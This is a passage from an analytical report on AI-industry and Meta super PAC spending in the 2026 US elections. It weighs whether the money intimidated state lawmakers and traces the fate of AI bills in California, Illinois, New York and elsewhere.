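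By the autumn, many candidates for higher office were using similar attacks. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It had found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. One of the new advertisements attacked Laurie Buckhout, a congressional candidate in North Carolina, for having the support of an AI super PAC. Another accused Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska of backing tax giveaways to Meta and Zuckerberg. The group wants Democrats to campaign this way and defines the topic broadly, including data centres and the cost of living. Its count also excludes state legislative races, where Meta's committees did most of their work.

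### Later races and the November results

AI money went to several more states after the spring primaries. The *Arizona Capitol Times* lists Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Ohio and South Dakota alongside California, Illinois and Texas, but doesn't separate Meta's spending from that of Google and others. ATEP became less of a threat as the general election approached because, as Anastasakos reports, $22 million of that summer's refunds to Meta came from ATEP's funds.

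Technology money had its clearest success in California. At least nine Democrats with business backing won legislative seats in November 2026, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). Many had beaten more progressive, union-backed Democrats. California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million on these contests, and Grow California spent $24 million. Together, the two groups accounted for 30% of all outside spending on the state's legislative races.

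Ada Briceño, a labour leader who ran for an Assembly seat in Orange and Los Angeles counties, had the strongest complaint of the losing candidates. California holds a single primary for all parties, and the top two candidates advance to the November ballot. Briceño had the state Democratic Party's endorsement, and her internal polling in April showed her well ahead of her closest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido. Special interests then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting Pulido before the primary on 2 June. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Chris Larsen, the cryptocurrency billionaire behind Grow California.

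Briceño told Wolffe that Pulido had survived the primary "because of the $10 million that was spent against me". Pulido, who went on to win the seat, did not respond to requests for comment. Briceño's explanation is plausible, given her early lead and the amount spent. Pulido's own campaign spent only $600,000, and the largest outside support for Briceño that Wolffe mentions was $500,000 from two cardrooms. But the evidence for her lead is a candidate's internal poll, and Wolffe does not say how much of the $9.2 million came from Meta or which donors paid for the attacks.

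The same kind of spending failed against Jackie Elward, a progressive Democrat with union support who ran for an Assembly seat north of San Francisco. Two Silicon Valley billionaires funded a super PAC that spent nearly $4 million on Elward's Democratic opponent, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026). The money became the main subject of the race, and Elward won. Analysts told KQED that technology groups had mostly succeeded elsewhere in the state by backing Democrats in safe Democratic districts, where voters angry at Trump's billionaire allies could vote for the industry's candidate without voting Republican.

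## Does the money intimidate lawmakers, and what do Meta and its operatives reply?

A legislator who fears Meta's money may drop a bill long before anyone votes, so election results can show whether the money wins seats but not whether it intimidates lawmakers. Sacha Haworth, executive director of the Tech Oversight Project, made this argument to Nguyen in September 2025, a week before ATEP's launch. Haworth said voters were never going to ask a legislator to stand up for Facebook, and the danger was that a large technology company would "give hundreds of millions of dollars to help your opponent win".

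Suppose a legislator is thinking of sponsoring an AI bill, and knows that a company opposes it and has set aside far more money than a statehouse campaign can normally raise. Even without a threat, the legislator may think that the company might fund a rival in the next primary, and that dropping or softening the bill would make this less likely. A legislator who thinks this and cares more about the seat than the bill will drop or soften it without the company spending anything.

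Haworth thought the timing added to the pressure. Leading the Future and META California both appeared in late August 2025, as California's legislature was finishing its session and shortly before Governor Gavin Newsom's 30 days to sign or veto its bills. "It was designed for maximum intimidation," Haworth said of those two groups, before ATEP existed. She added that politicians have "larger ambitions" and that what they did now would follow them. The timing is her only evidence of intent, though, and a company preparing for the 2026 elections might have chosen late August anyway.

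Haworth's group, the Tech Oversight Project, extended the criticism to ATEP a week after its launch. *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge* describes the new committee as "meant explicitly to target bills like these", referring to AB 1064, a California bill on children's use of chatbots. It also quotes Haworth asking, "How many super PACs does one industry need?" Meta had spoken to Axios about poorly crafted state proposals in general but had not mentioned AB 1064. Candidates elected in November 2026 could do nothing about bills before then, so if ATEP affected those bills at all, it did so through the expectations of legislators already in office.

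### The cryptocurrency precedent

Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry, which it says put more than $170 million into congressional races in 2024 and used its money to "discipline sitting lawmakers and candidates". Public Citizen says Meta's $65 million is for pushing back against state lawmakers who support AI rules, but gives no example of a lawmaker Meta has disciplined.

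Fairshake provides clearer examples. Robert Peters, an Illinois state senator, had voted for state regulation of cryptocurrency before running for Congress in 2026. A few weeks before the primary, according to Semafor, Fairshake sent voters an advertisement saying that he had taken "nearly $140,000" in "corporate money". Peters finished third. La Shawn Ford, who according to Fortune (2026) had supported state rules on both AI and cryptocurrency, won his primary despite Fairshake's opposition. An ambitious state legislator could learn from Peters that a vote may bring an attack on an unrelated subject in a later race, though Ford's win suggests that a candidate can still win after such an attack.

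Molly White, an independent researcher who criticises the technology industry, says in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that AI super PACs are "sending a message to other candidates" who may be considering a position on AI rules. White was discussing Leading the Future and Public First, not Meta, and expected whichever side won to use its victories as a threat. Safety advocates' money could therefore also intimidate opponents of regulation.

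Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more cautious in the same article. She called the AI groups' spending "a real experiment" in whether such money can sway races the way the companies want. That uncertainty could make legislators careful, because they can't predict any better than the companies which races the money will decide.

### What Meta and its consultants answer

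Meta and its consultants describe their work as supporting allies rather than punishing opponents. Neither Rice nor Baker mentioned defeating anyone in their statements at ATEP's launch, and Meta promised a positive campaign in Illinois. Meta did not respond to a reporter's request for comment for an August 2026 article on AI money in state races, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

The Texas records fit this description, since Waltens lists only spending in support of candidates, and eight of the 12 candidates were House incumbents. A *Houston Chronicle* article, excerpted in The Weaker Party's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026), describes the committee's first digital advertisements, which supported Kelly Hancock and two state Senate candidates. Hancock's advertisement was about keeping taxes low and did not mention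 AI or data centres.

The Illinois records are less informative. Follow the Money IL lists 39 payments by 9 March 2026, all to one firm, Progressive Campaign Solutions, but doesn't show which candidates they were meant to help or hurt. No attack advertisement by any of Meta's four committees is known in either state, so Meta seems to have adopted Fairshake's practice of supporting candidates but not its practice of attacking them.

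Haworth warned about money that helps an opponent, so a promise to stay positive doesn't address her concern. Making Our Tomorrow's $172,000 for Adam Braun was bad for Demi Palecek even if no advertisement mentioned her. Meta's habit of backing incumbents in Texas is a better reply, because sitting legislators have less to fear from a committee that mostly protects them, but the eight House members now have a reason to keep Meta's goodwill. In Illinois, though, Meta backed only one incumbent, Jaime Andrade.

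Even if Meta's money only helps elect allies and frightens no one, it could still change policy. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics, told WYSU that this kind of spending shapes "who is at the table" when legislators write new laws. Meta would presumably accept that description, since it is close to ATEP's stated purpose.

Meta's funding in California is harder to reconcile with a purely friendly campaign. California Leads, which Meta and Google jointly fund, said its corporate donors would not choose candidates or shape strategy, according to Simple News Channel's *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* (2026). If Meta has no say in the group's strategy, it cannot promise that the group will stay positive.

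Jessie Lopez, a Santa Ana councilmember who ran for the state Assembly, faced mailers accusing her of voting to give herself a 500% raise. Her campaign's response, *Dismantling the Lies About Jessie Lopez*, lists California Leads among the groups that supported her opponent or attacked her, and puts its spending at $427,844 by 4 May 2026. It does not break that total down into support and attacks, and it attributes the mailer it describes in most detail to landlord and property groups. Meta funded California Leads, which was active in a race with harsh attacks, but there is no proof that Meta's money paid for them.

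Meta's rule against making contributions in expectation of a return does little to rebut the charge that its money intimidates lawmakers. A super PAC's independent spending is not a contribution to a candidate, and Haworth's argument does not depend on a deal, because a legislator can give in without ever speaking to the company.

### How far $45 million could go

Meta's Illinois committee spent about $750,000 on four races, an average of $187,500 each. At that rate, ATEP's original $45 million would cover 240 races. The country has roughly 7,400 state legislators, so if Meta picked races at random, each legislator would have only about a 3% chance of having their race picked.

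Meta would choose its targets deliberately. But even if each of the 210 relevant bills that the Future of Privacy Forum counted in 2025 had a different lead sponsor, ATEP could have funded an opponent for every sponsor for about $39 million. The cost would have been lower because not all of the sponsors would have been up for election in 2026.

The estimate depends heavily on how much a race costs. In Texas, Meta's committee spent only about $27,000 on each House incumbent, and at that rate $45 million would cover more than 1,600 races. In California, where races cost far more, several donors together put $9.2 million into the primary that Ada Briceño lost. META California's $20 million would cover only two such contests. Meta also lost three races in Illinois, so paying for a campaign does not guarantee a win.

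Even so, the calculation helps explain how unspent money can deter legislators. Everyone who might be a target can worry about the same dollar, even though Meta can spend it only once. ATEP had spent just over $329,000 by the end of 2025, mostly on polling, consultants and lawyers, according to TechStory. That is less than 1% of its money. A legislator planning bills for 2026 would have seen that ATEP had nearly all its money left, but would not have seen a list of its targets.

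The money deters legislators only if they believe Meta would use it against them. Fairshake earned a reputation for doing so by attacking candidates. Meta's committees have no comparable record, so legislators who fear them are judging them largely by what other super PACs have done.

The claim that the money intimidates lawmakers is also hard to disprove, because critics can treat heavy spending as an attack and light spending as a sign that the threat worked. Better evidence would be a sponsor who withdrew or weakened a bill because of the money, or a legislator who admitted changing a vote because of it.

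### The refunds

ATEP refunded $22 million and META California refunded $3 million in July and August 2026. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds part of "adjustments" and declined to explain further, Anastasakos reports. Meta may have decided that the spending was not working, or that little more was needed once the primaries were over.

Other AI donors were also pulling back. Greg Brockman reportedly cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future. Sledge found that only 5% of the direct spending by Leading the Future and Public First had gone to contested congressional general elections. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Meta may have concluded the same about state races, but it has not said so.

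After the refunds, ATEP's $45 million would cover about 122 races at the Illinois price per race, instead of 240. The *New York Times* reported the refunds only on 16 October, so the news probably came too late to reassure legislators deciding how to vote that summer.

The refunds make Meta look less willing to fight. It took back nearly half of ATEP's money before the 2026 general election, which suggests it doesn't see a need to punish its critics that year. But Meta could replace the money whenever it liked, so the refunds are weaker evidence about later elections.

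### What happened to the bills

Newsom signed SB 53, California's safety law for the largest AI models, on 29 September 2025, six days after ATEP's launch and about a month after the announcements that Haworth called intimidating. Two weeks later he vetoed AB 1064, objecting that it could lead to a ban on minors' use of chatbots. The super PACs may have influenced the veto, but the industry was also fighting AB 1064 in more ordinary ways. The Tech Oversight Project describes lobbying by several trade groups and more than 90 digital advertisements from the American Innovators Network, which is backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

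New York is a weaker test because its legislature passed its safety bill for large AI models in June 2025, before Leading the Future or any of Meta's committees appeared. Only Governor Kathy Hochul's decision in December to sign an amended version came afterwards.

Illinois provides better evidence about legislators, because they voted for stricter AI rules three months after Meta spent money in their own primaries. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reports that a safety bill for developers of large AI models passed with nearly unanimous support and had reached Governor JB Pritzker by mid-June. The bill borrows from the California and New York laws and adds a requirement for independent audits. But joining a nearly unanimous vote is fairly safe, because no super PAC can punish a whole legislature. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, took a greater risk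 than the colleagues who voted with her.

Lawmakers do not seem to be retreating from AI regulation overall. Nationally, legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum. Route Fifty (2026) reports that California had more than 50 bills to regulate AI under consideration by March, although that count covers the whole session from December 2024 and so includes bills older than META California. Conservative states such as Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed chatbot laws.

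Levy reports that legislators had moved from broad AI laws to narrower bills, and that Colorado weakened its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2026. Levy attributes the change to governors who had vetoed or resisted the broader bills, though intimidation might well have the same effect. In Colorado, the pressure came from Governor Jared Polis.

It would be hard to tell whether worry about Meta's money led a Republican legislator to drop an AI bill, because fear of angering the White House could also have been the reason. In Utah, Doug Fiefia's bill, HB 286, failed after the White House sent its memo opposing it. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, which supported AI safety legislation in Utah, told Axios that the memo caused "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". In Florida, House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring up an AI bill and said he shared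 the White House's view. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* attributes Republican legislators' caution to fear of angering the White House, not to super PACs.

No lawmaker quoted in this coverage says that Meta's money changed a bill or a vote. Josh Lowenthal said that Silicon Valley's election money scared him, but he did not say that it changed his work. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune that AI super PACs' efforts would "certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote", but he did not cite a vote that had already changed.

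Few legislators would admit to abandoning a bill to save their seats, but some do complain about pressure. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to object that officials were pressing colleagues in Utah and elsewhere to abandon AI bills. If Meta's money had killed bills in several states, one might expect at least a few sponsors to have complained too. The absence of such complaints is modest evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't do much to show whether the money kept legislators from writing bills in the first place.

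### The Bores race

Alex Bores most resembles the legislator in Haworth's argument, although Meta was not involved in his case. Bores had sponsored New York's AI safety law, and an early advertisement against him said that laws like it would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026, finishing second. Bores said his opponents had spent more than $10 million and had "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them".

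The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's side supported Bores, so this interpretation is a favorable one. Bores also benefited from money that few state legislators could expect, including $3.3 million from a super PAC launched by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

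The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same AI safety law and supported a moratorium on new data centres, but the industry did not target him in the same way. A legislator comparing the two men might conclude that voting for an AI bill, or even co-sponsoring one, is safe, but that becoming its public face is dangerous. If AI money does intimidate state lawmakers, the effect may therefore be easier to see in how many are willing to take the lead on a bill than in how they vote.
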